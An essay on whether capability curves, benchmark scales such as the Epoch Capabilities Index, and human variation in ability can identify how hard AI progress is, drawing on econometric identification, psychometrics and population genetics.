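# What Capability Distributions Can and Cannot Show About the Difficulty of AI Progress

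## Identification and the difficulty of progress

The difficulty of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the research labour, computing power and time needed to raise AI capability from one stated level to another. Capability here means how well a person or a system performs on a stated set of tasks. Many forecasts depend on this difficulty, but no instrument measures it. People therefore argue about it from what they can observe: how widely human ability varies, the curves of AI performance on standard tests (benchmarks), which systems lead the public rankings, and the fact that evolution produced minds. Economists have long had the same problem with supply and demand. Before estimating a quantity, they ask whether unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value or leave several values possible. If the data would determine it, they call the quantity identified.

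Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued against a very common inference of this sort. It holds that because people differ enormously in ability while their brains are nearly the same, the gap between a slow person and a brilliant one must be a small gap in design, so a machine that has reached the bottom of the human range should reach the top soon afterwards. Grace replied that the smartest people may have no better design than anyone else and may just be better copies of the same design. She imagined a yard of rocket cars, some of which go at hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair, because it already has nearly all the design work that went into the fast ones. Somebody building a first car from nothing, who has just got it to crawl, may have two centuries of work ahead.

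A reader of Grace's post objected that computers might quickly become better copies of whatever design they have, and that one design may allow a wider range of intelligence than humans show. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is by definition the best anyone has built, and that it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That seems a fair reply, though it rests on a view of how engineering projects go rather than on the spread of human scores.

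AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, separates performance from development effort, the work of building a machine that performs at a given level. The common argument infers a distance in effort from a spread in performance, so to be valid it needs a premise linking the two. Grace named one such premise, that the harm from a single mutation might track the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. AI Impacts suggested others. If people were getting smarter quickly through new features of brain architecture, such features could not be very hard to find, and if spending more energy on thought made people much smarter, scaling up should be worthwhile. Each of these premises concerns why people differ. Without one of them, the spread is poor evidence about effort, since mutation and selection could maintain it however hard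 the engineering was.

### Identification in econometrics

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The first, estimation, goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them, and larger samples make it more accurate. The second, identification, goes from that distribution to the behaviour behind it, and a larger sample may not help at all.

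The textbook example of an identification problem is estimating supply and demand curves from market data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification, Lewbel (2018) traces the problem to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards and was really a supply curve. Each recorded price and quantity is a point where supply and demand cross. When demand shifts while supply stays put, these points trace out the supply curve but give only one point on each demand curve, so the slope of demand could be almost anything. Another decade of the same kind of data would not narrow it down.

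*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines identification precisely. In the paper, a structure is a complete account of how hidden causes generate the data, and a model is the set of structures the investigator is willing to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every structure observationally equivalent to the true one.

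Under this definition, we can show that the data do not identify a quantity by describing just one pair of possible worlds that yield exactly the same data but differ in that quantity. Proving that the data do identify it is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every such pair.

Identification also comes in degrees. A quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than the full range of logically possible values but larger than a single point. Lewbel's definition of a completely unidentified quantity is rather strict, since it requires every possible value to be observationally equivalent to every other.

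An investigator can shrink the set by adding assumptions, but inference loses credibility as its assumptions grow stronger. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) restates this principle, which the econometrician Charles Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Koopmans and Reiersol had already warned against choosing a model because it identifies what the researcher wants to know. The alternative is to collect new data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski 2025) stresses that this must be data of a different type, not more of the same.

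### A small model of difficulty

Applying the test to AI takes a definition of difficulty that is precise enough to be wrong about. Let A be capability, measured on some stated scale, and let R be inputs, meaning everything spent on progress per year: researchers' work, computing power, data and money, rolled into one number. Let d(A) be the inputs needed per unit of capability when capability stands at A. Then

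dA/dt = R/d(A).

Capability rises quickly when inputs are large or when d, the difficulty per point of capability, is low. The total difficulty of getting from one level to another is the area under d between them, which equals the total inputs used along the way. Stretching the capability scale changes the difficulty per point but not the total between two particular systems.

The equation descends from a well-known one in *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimization power", the effort applied, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's 2014 summary of that chapter for a reading group, labels the equation "true by definition". The label is correct, so no curve of progress can refute the equation or determine optimization power and recalcitrance separately.

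To see this, take any rising path A(t), with slope A′(t), and any positive difficulty function d whatever. Now choose

R(t) = d(A(t)) · A′(t).

Put this R into the model and the observed path comes out exactly. The construction works for a difficulty that is constant, one that explodes and one that falls towards zero. If nobody observes R, the path does not even partially identify d, since every difficulty function is observationally equivalent to every other. (A record of progress resembles the pig-iron record in this respect: each point on it is the joint result of effort and difficulty.)

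In two hypothetical worlds, capability starts at 20 points and rises by 10 points a year for four years. In the level world, each point requires 5 units of input throughout. In the steep world, a point requires 5 units at the start, and this requirement doubles with every 10 points gained.

| Year | Capability in both worlds | Inputs per year, level world | Inputs per year, steep world |
|---|---|---|---|
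| 0 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 800 |

Someone who sees only the capability column cannot tell which world it came from. Yet the four years took 200 units of spending in the level world and about 1,080 in the steep one, and the next 10 points will take 50 units in the first and about 1,150 in the second. If spending stays flat in the level world and keeps doubling in the steep one, both will continue to gain 10 points a year and their capability records will remain identical. That may not matter to a forecaster who is sure that spending will keep its old pattern, but it matters if spending changes. If spending is held at the rate reached at the end of year four, the level world still gains its next 10 points in a year, while the steep world takes about 17 months to gain them and nearly three years to gain the 10 after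 that.

Even rough knowledge of inputs narrows the possibilities, which is called partial identification. Suppose an auditor can establish only that annual spending in year four was between 4 and 20 times what it was in year zero. Capability was rising at the same speed at both dates, so the cost of a point must also have risen by a factor of between 4 and 20. This range rules out the level world but is consistent with the steep one, where the factor is 16, and with many others.

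Outsiders mostly lack such an audit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) begins with a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which R is research labour raised to a power and d(A) is a power of A. It lists among the biggest unknowns how fast algorithms improve inside the AI companies and how those companies divide their research spending between people, data and computing for different purposes. It is therefore fair to treat R as largely unobserved in the public record, though some estimates do use measured inputs. Even with measured inputs, the data identify certain ratios of parameters but not each parameter separately, because the technology level in such models has no natural units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this point about a related model.

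Identification is harder when AI systems do part of the research, because R then depends on A. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analysed Bostrom's equation on that assumption, noting that Bostrom gave no units for its terms. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a straight line and there is no explosion. These cases produce different curves, but we can infer only the ratio of effort to recalcitrance from them. Multiplying both by the same positive function of intelligence would leave the curve unchanged while changing the difficulty of progress.

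### Scores at a single date

A snapshot, such as a list of every system's score today, fails for another reason: it carries no information about d above the best score. Suppose the best system scores 60. Building a system at any level took inputs equal to the area under d up to that level, so d could triple beyond 60, or become so large that progress stops at 61, without changing any score on the list. Complete records of each system's inputs would not help, because those also depend only on d up to 60. In a similar example from Lewbel, an experimenter can learn how an outcome varies with temperature only at temperatures the laboratory can reach, which may not include a million degrees.

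Plenty of people may score above the best machine, and their scores show that some physical system can perform at those levels. Human scores are still no exception, because we cannot infer from them what it would cost to get a machine there. Research spending did not produce the people, and d(A) played no part in how they got their scores.

Any claim about difficulty beyond the frontier must therefore rest on an assumption about d there, usually that d has a fixed mathematical form. Lewbel calls the general strategy identification by functional form. Tadepalli's model, for example, assumes that the responsiveness of capability and efficiency to technology is constant at every level of technology, which Tadepalli flags as a particularly important assumption for capability. A forecaster may defend such a choice as the simplest one that fits. Manski quotes Richard Swinburne, who holds that simplicity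 is evidence of truth, and replies that he knows of no serious foundation for this belief. The choice of capability scale also affects which form is simplest, because a cost per point that is constant on one scale rises or falls on another.

### Belief and the likelihood ratio

Many people who argue about AI think in degrees of belief, and may feel that identification sets too high a bar. Evidence can be worth having without fixing anything. Bayes's rule states what it is worth:

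odds after the data = odds before × P(data | easy)/P(data | hard).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If the data are equally probable whether progress is easy or hard, the ratio is 1. Someone who initially put the probability that progress is easy at 30% then stays at 30%, however striking the data look.

The common argument about human ability is slightly better. Grace allowed that the spread among people is some evidence that progress is easy, but its strength is limited by the prior probability that harmful mutations alone could produce the spread. Call that probability q, and suppose it is the same whether progress is easy or hard. The spread then has probability at least q if progress is hard and at most 1 if it is easy, so the likelihood ratio in favor of "easy" cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 0.9, a person who starts at 50% for "easy" can rise to 53% at most. If q is 0.5, they can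 rise to 67% at most. Grace thought that, without further knowledge, q should not be very low.

Bayesians have sometimes treated identification as a problem only for other statisticians. San Martín and González (2010) recall the statistician Dennis Lindley's famous 1971 remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", and the controversy around the subject since. Lindley was right that the Bayesian calculation can always be done if the prior (the beliefs held before seeing the data) is a proper probability distribution. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replied that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data leave beliefs about some quantities unchanged.

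Data can change an observer's beliefs about some quantities that they don't identify. Suppose an observer gives even odds to the level world and the steep world, and thinks that in either world research budgets stay flat with probability 0.8 and double every year with probability 0.2. Level difficulty with doubling budgets would make capability accelerate, and steep difficulty with flat budgets would make it slow down. The steady rise of 10 points a year therefore requires either level difficulty with flat budgets or steep difficulty with doubling budgets, so its probability is 0.8 in the level world and 0.2 in the steep one. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the observer's belief in level difficulty from 50% to 80%.

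So the curve has changed belief about a quantity that it does not identify. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that data can change belief about an unidentified quantity only through the identified one, and only if the prior links the two. Here the curve identifies the ratio of inputs to difficulty along the path, and the observer's opinion about budgets links that ratio to difficulty.

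The 80% is only as reliable as that opinion. A second observer who thinks doubling budgets are four times as likely as flat ones would arrive at 20% from the same curve. Ten more years of steady progress would not change either estimate, because the remaining explanations all predict that progress equally well. The budget figures would settle the disagreement.

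## Test scores and the scales built from them

In the two hypothetical worlds above, capability rose by exactly 10 points a year, which assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability at 20 as at 50. Most tests of ability don't justify that assumption. They can show that one person or system did better than another, but the size of the gap depends on which questions the test-makers chose and how they turned answers into points. Such scores form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps represent equal differences, and only the zero and the unit are set by convention.

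The economists Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, imagined a test of three skills that pupils always learn in the same order. The steps between the seemingly natural scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 may differ in value. If the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the last step is worth the most. If they are literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin, most people would put nearly all the value on the first step.

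Suppose two groups of twenty pupils are tested on three skills. In each group, two pupils have no skills and two have all three. In the first group, fourteen of the others have one skill and two have two, while in the second group, two have one skill and fourteen have two. If each skill counts for one point, the second group is 0.73 standard deviations (SD) ahead. If the step from one skill to two counts for almost nothing, the gap almost disappears, and if only that step counts, the gap is 1.20 SD. Bond and Lang concluded that, without an outside standard, the gap could be anything between 0 and 1.20 SD. Their real data on American children's reading allowed a nearly as wide range of results. Some order-preserving scales showed no growth in the gap between black and white pupils from kindergarten to third grade, while others showed twice the growth found on the published scale.

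### IQ and Elo ratings

IQ scores follow a bell curve because test makers assign them that way. They give the test to a large sample, rank the results, and convert the ranks into scores that fit a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Someone who beats about 84% of the sample gets 115, and someone who beats about 98% gets 130. This procedure would produce the same curve even if the underlying ability were as skewed as wealth, so the curve is not evidence of how ability is distributed.

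Raw scores don't avoid this problem, since the same people can produce very differently shaped distributions on tests with different questions. Many small influences tend to produce a normal curve if they add together, but they produce a skewed one if they multiply. Bond and Lang had no strong view on how ability is distributed, and pointed out that many economists equate skill with earnings, which are very skewed. The practice of assuming a normal distribution has spread to AI. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fixes its ability scale for language models by requiring abilities to be normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1.

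Elo ratings, which began in chess and now also rank AI models, do have a unit, based on the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 200 means odds of about 3 to 1, with a draw counted as half a win. A player who goes from 1000 to 1200 has made the same gain as one who goes from 2600 to 2800, in the sense that each would be about a 3-to-1 favourite against their former self. But a keen beginner may make the first gain in months, while almost nobody ever makes the second, so the size of an Elo gain doesn't show how much effort it took.

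### What rescaling can do

If test scores only give us an order, any change of scale that keeps that order is as valid as the original. Suppose a system scores 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. One analyst reports 2 raised to the power of the score, which gives 2, 4 and 8, and another reports the score's base-2 logarithm, which gives 0, 1 and about 1.6.

| Year | Original score | Exponential scale | Logarithmic scale |
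|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |

The yearly gains are steady in the first column (1 and 1), grow in the second (2 and 4) and shrink in the third (1 and 0.58). A suitable rescaling can turn any rising curve into a straight line, an explosion or a plateau. In the previous section, only the inputs were unknown, but an ordinal scale also leaves the shape of the capability path undetermined.

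Rescaling can also reverse comparisons between averages, as research on happiness shows. Surveys ask people whether they are, say, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang (*The sad truth about happiness scales*, 2019) showed that the usual methods cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount within each.

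The mechanism is simple. Suppose happiness h is normally distributed in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace h by exp(ch), where c is a positive number. Nobody changes places, but the group's average becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

A group with a larger spread gets a larger boost. Suppose one group has a mean of 1.0 and an SD of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.8 and an SD of 1.2. The first is happier on average on the original scale. With c = 1, the averages become 4.48 and 4.57, so the second is happier on the new scale. This happens because the new scale gives more weight to the very happy, and the second group has more of them.

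In an empirical appendix under the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) applied such rescalings to nine well-known findings. Two groups would rank the same way on every scale only if, among other conditions, nobody in one group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the other chose the highest. No comparison met this condition. When they ranked 59 countries, Nigeria came fifth if happiness was normally distributed, first if it was skewed to the right about as much as American wealth, and last if it was skewed equally far to the left. The rank correlation between the two skewed lists was 0.19. With a normal distribution, a percentage point of unemployment reduced average happiness 1.73 times as much as a point of inflation. With a modest skew to the right, the two reduced it equally, and with a large one, unemployment appeared to increase it.

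Some results took a much more drastic rescaling to reverse than others, and the relation between age and happiness kept a fairly stable shape in Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal under the scales tested. The reversals concern averages over groups with different spreads, so they give no reason to doubt that when two people report honestly on the same scale, the one who reports more happiness is happier. For AI, the lesson applies to statements about average capability and the size of gains, and much less to statements about which of two models is better.

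### Item response theory

Psychologists have tried to do better than ranks. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − δ))),

where θ is the person's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α, called discrimination, measures how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A person who took a hard test and a person who took an easy one can then appear on the same scale, provided enough questions or people link the two tests.

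Some psychometricians hold that θ is an interval scale. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, Ballou (2009) reviewed the dispute for people who use test scores to judge schools. He noted that raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in θ on a very hard question as on a very easy one with the same discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with most other ideas about learning, such as those based on how long it takes to master each question or how hard a teacher must work.

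Ballou gave the example of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, a widely used American test that was scaled by item response theory in 1981. The average mathematics score rose by 186 points between first and second grade, by 23 between fourth and fifth, and not at all between eleventh and twelfth. The standard deviation of pupils' scores also fell, from 158 to 20. Older pupils may learn less each year and become more alike. But if each further point takes more learning as the questions get harder, the scale compresses differences at its upper end, and the same pattern would appear even if pupils learned at a steady rate.

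### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a close relative of item response theory to combine many AI benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

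C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is large if scores climb quickly from near 0% to near 100%. The S-shaped function σ links capability to score. The main difference from standard item response theory is that each data point is a whole benchmark score, because answers to individual questions are often unavailable.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. No model had to be tested on every benchmark. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place all three benchmarks and both models on the same scale. This lets the scale extend well beyond the range of any single benchmark.

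The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and dividing every C and D by some number while multiplying every slope by it leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper sets the zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The public index uses other anchors, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes. Nothing important depends on this choice, just as nothing important depends on measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If one gain is twice another on one of these scales, it is also twice the other on the second scale.

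The choice of link goes deeper. Replace every capability C by e^C and every difficulty D by e^D, and call the results C* and D*. The equation becomes

score = C*^α/(C*^α + D*^α).

The predicted scores are all unchanged, but a steady yearly rise in C becomes exponential growth in C*. Both versions are legitimate. *Probability Time Trials*, a note on the simplest item response model, gives both and describes the second as the most intuitive and the first as possibly the most natural. Any order-preserving function can rescale C without changing the predictions, as long as the link changes to compensate. The psychometrician Frederic Lord, whom Ballou quotes, made such a change in 1975 and saw "no firm basis" for preferring the usual ability scale to his new one. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies this point to measuring AI.

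The choice of scale has a large effect on real comparisons. In a fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times the first, although many people had found GPT-4 the more impressive advance. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second jump less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. The choice of scale alone could also explain the mismatch. Because of the way WinoGrande anchors the index, a model with score C is predicted to give e^C right answers per wrong answer on that test. This number goes from 2.7 to 5.1 to 13.6 for the three models, so the second jump is 3.7 times the first. Measured in wrong answers per right answer, the models go from 0.36 to 0.20 to 0.07, and the first jump is larger.

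This affects policy as well as impressions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the index in company safety rules that take effect when AI progress is well above trend, for instance at double the expected rate. Changing the link could affect whether a rate has doubled, although moving the anchors would not.

### The case for the usual scale

A branch of mathematics called conjoint measurement provides a serious reply to all this. Ballou explains it through trade-offs. Suppose that replacing pupil A with pupil B exactly offsets replacing an easy question with a certain harder one, and that replacing C with D offsets the same change of question. Then, in a definite sense, the gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D. If all such trade-offs are consistent, and we insist on writing success as a function of ability minus difficulty, we can choose only the scale's zero and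 unit. The exponential version above still predicts every score, but equal gaps on it don't represent equal trade-offs.

Ballou accepts the mathematics but doubts that it gives users of test scores what they want. Real answers rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, and each pupil answers too few questions for a strict check. There may also be more than one legitimate interval scale. In Ballou's example, a firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the output of each pair. A measurement theorist derives a productivity scale from the trade-offs between workers and machines. An engineer with a stopwatch then finds that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and proposes the worker's share as the measure. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's, so the theorist counts a rise from 25% to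 50% of the time as equal to a rise from 50% to 100%, while the engineer counts the second as twice the first. Both scales are sound, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about. Equal capability gaps on the Epoch index are equal, at best, in the sense that they offset equal gaps in benchmark difficulty, which may have little to do with research effort.

Ho and colleagues tested their choice of link by replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, so that score = α(C − D) between those limits. The straight line had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve. But two standard criteria slightly favoured the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues judged that both links did similarly well in cross-validation, which hides some of the scores and predicts them from the rest.

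Yet the two links imply different gains in capability from the same scores. On the straight line, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on the S-curve it takes three times as much. Having many benchmarks of different difficulty should reduce this difference, since a model near the top of one test is in the middle of another, but the scores did not show which link was better. Both links also depend on C − D, so comparing them provides no evidence against the exponential scale, which fits exactly as well as the S-curve by construction.

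The index still has considerable support. It is about the simplest model that could work, and its S-shape matches how benchmark scores usually change with time and computing power. It predicts scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R² is 0.81. However, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, so one number does not capture everything. Simplicity also depends on the scale, as the previous section noted, and good predictions of scores support every exact rescaling of the index equally.

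Linking scores to something outside the benchmarks would be more useful. Bond and Lang recommended this for school tests, for example by linking scores to later earnings. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is based on how long people take to do the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, finding an R² of 0.85 between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. The median R² for a single benchmark was 0.62. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

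This is evidence that the index tracks something beyond its own tests, and task length has a unit that anyone can understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret than task length. However, the comparison doesn't settle whether to measure progress in hours or in the logarithm of hours, and steady progress in the logarithm is accelerating progress in hours. The hours a person spends on a task also don't measure the labour and computing power needed to build a machine that can do it.

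A high correlation is also a weak test of whether a scale is evenly spaced. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have an R² of 0.95 with their own squares, even though the gaps between the squares keep growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and a capability measure built from different benchmarks, but this is likewise weak evidence about spacing. The rank correlation, 0.97 across 118 model versions, is more useful because it suggests that the order of the models does not depend much on which tests went into the index.

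### Claims that hold on every scale

Models keep their order under any increasing rescaling of the scores. If GPT-5 is above GPT-4 on the Epoch index, it is also above GPT-4 on the exponential version. A different set of benchmarks might change the ranking, but a different increasing function relating the same capabilities to scores cannot.

Changing the scale also leaves dates unchanged. If one developer's best model passes another's in March, it does so in March on every scale. Lags measured in time don't change either. A laboratory that reaches in November the level a rival reached in March is eight months behind, whatever name or number we give that level. A lag in months is therefore safer to quote than a lead in points, though it may grow or shrink as the leader's pace changes.

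One group of models has a higher average score than another on every order-preserving scale if at least as large a share of its models clears every threshold, and a larger share clears at least one. Suppose one company's three models score 40, 50 and 60 and another's score 45, 55 and 65. The second company has the higher average on every such scale. If its models scored 20, 55 and 80 instead, its average would still be higher on the original scale, by 51.7 to 50, but it would be lower after taking logarithms of the scores.

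## Variation in ability among humans

The best-known argument from human variation is about where Einstein belongs on a scale of intelligence. In lectures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew the scale as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein crowded near the left end. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) defended the drawing. It argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that although Einstein may have had a few genetic "engine tweaks", the two are far closer to each other in design than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee.

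The essay was mostly about how much room there is above Einstein, but other writers concluded that AI might pass through the human range quickly. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the train of AI progress "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". A member of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which Grace ran online in 2014, complained that the book gave little justification for this claim near the passage. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017) illustrated the idea with imaginary dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

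Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. The human range is therefore a narrow band in the space of possible designs, compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a human.
3. The effort needed to improve an AI is roughly proportional to the distance it has to travel in that space.
4. So an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

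Hardly anyone disputes that human brains are alike. The problem is inferring from this that AI needs little effort to get from one level of human ability to another. Grace argued against this inference with the rocket cars and with a more extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, and AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is what matters most. Grace agreed that the difference was important and said that this was the point, since brains can be alike in structure and still differ in ways that structure doesn't reveal.

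AI Impacts added evidence that humans vary widely in performance, even if they vary little in design. A 1957 study by Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about four times as fast over a mile as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly identical designs. Test-makers set the spread of IQ scores, but not that of running speeds or research output. AI Impacts acknowledged that learning and non-cognitive skills might account for much of the difference in intellectual work.

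### Mutation and selection

Grace's reply depends on the claim that people would differ considerably in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. A short calculation shows how this could happen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out its core about a century ago.

New harmful mutations arise in every generation. Selection removes them slowly, because each one costs its carriers only a small part of their expected number of children. Let μ be the chance that a working copy of a gene mutates into a harmful version in one generation, and let s be the fraction of expected children that a person loses by carrying one harmful copy. If the harmful version makes up a fraction p of all copies, mutation adds about μ to that fraction in each generation and selection removes about ps. The two balance when

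p = μ/s.

With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 1%, for example, the harmful version settles at 1 copy in 1,000.

This formula assumes that one copy of a harmful gene version does some harm. Many genetic diseases appear only in people with two copies, and if selection acted only on those people, the harmful versions would become much more common. Judd, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, examined 796 genes linked only to diseases of this kind. In nearly all of them, harmful versions were too rare for selection to be acting only on people with two copies. They concluded that a single copy usually does some harm as well, too little for a doctor to notice but enough for selection to act on. The simple formula therefore applies more widely than one would expect from lists of diseases.

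Now suppose that each harmful copy lowers ability by a points. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so the gene adds about 2pa² to the variance of ability (the square of the SD), which at balance is 2μa²/s. Mutations that do more damage probably also cost more children. The simplest assumption is that s = ka, where k is the fraction of expected children lost for each point of ability lost, whether or not the lost ability is the reason. The gene's contribution then becomes 2μa/k. To add up all the genes, let U be the average number of new mutations of this kind per birth, which is 2μ summed over the genes. If every mutation does the same damage, then

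variance = Ua/k.

The same result follows from a standard formula for the variance in fitness, meaning expected number of children. *A quantitative genetic model of background selection in humans* gives this variance as Us at balance. Each point of ability corresponds to k units of fitness, so dividing by k² gives the variance in ability, which is again Ua/k.

The formula doesn't measure how hard it is to design a better brain. U is the number of mutations, a is the damage one mutation does, and k relates that damage to the loss of children. Two worlds could have the same values for all three even if engineers needed a decade to get from average to top human ability in one and a thousand years in the other.

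An invented example shows that small effects can add up to a wide spread. Suppose that half of all babies carry one new mutation of this kind (U = 0.5), that each mutation lowers ability by half a point (a = 0.5), and that each lost point reduces a person's expected number of children by 0.1% (k = 0.001). The variance in ability is then 250, so the SD is nearly 16 points, close to the 15 of an IQ scale. Each mutation reduces the expected number of children by only 0.05%, so it lasts about 2,000 generations on average, and the typical person carries about 1,000 mutations. Even someone three SDs above average in ability carries about 905.

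These figures are illustrative, but we can compare one with real measurements. New mutations in the example add Ua² = 0.125 to the variance per generation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that estimates of this increase for many traits and species centre on about 0.1% of the variance due to environment. If environment contributed a variance of 150 on the IQ scale, 0.1% of it would be 0.15 per generation.

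### What geneticists have found

The assumption that selection against a mutation is proportional to the damage it does has some support. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) compared genes using the UK Biobank, a large British research database. People with a disabled copy of a gene tend to do worse on a test of fluid intelligence the more strongly selection acts against losing that gene, and the relationship is close to linear. Lower intelligence may not be the reason for the selection, because a disabled gene can harm many other traits. Judd and colleagues favour a different rule, in which selection against a mutation is proportional to the sum of its squared effects on all the traits under selection.

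The small share of variation that rare mutations explain gives less support to the simple story. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA account for 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance, which is equivalent to an SD of 1.5 IQ points. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, an analysis of 485,930 people, identifies eight genes in which such variants have large harmful effects. But most people don't carry any given rare variant, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

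Most DNA does not code for proteins, so this estimate leaves a lot out. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. The measured variants accounted for 33% of the variance in fluid intelligence, while comparisons of relatives suggested 41%. Averaged over 34 traits, rare variants (those with a frequency below 1%) accounted for about 22% of the heritability found in the genomes, mostly from outside protein-coding DNA. For education the rare-variant share was 43%, the highest of any trait. If the share for fluid intelligence is between 22% and 43%, rare variants explain roughly 7 to 14% of its variance, which corresponds to an SD of 4 to 6 IQ points.

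That may still be too low, because Wainschtein and colleagues did not count variants with frequencies below 0.01%, and most mutations as harmful as those in the invented example would be rarer than that. Such mutations could account for some of the gap between 33% and 41%, although the gap was not statistically significant. Even so, harmful mutations held in balance by selection probably explain a minority of the differences in test scores.

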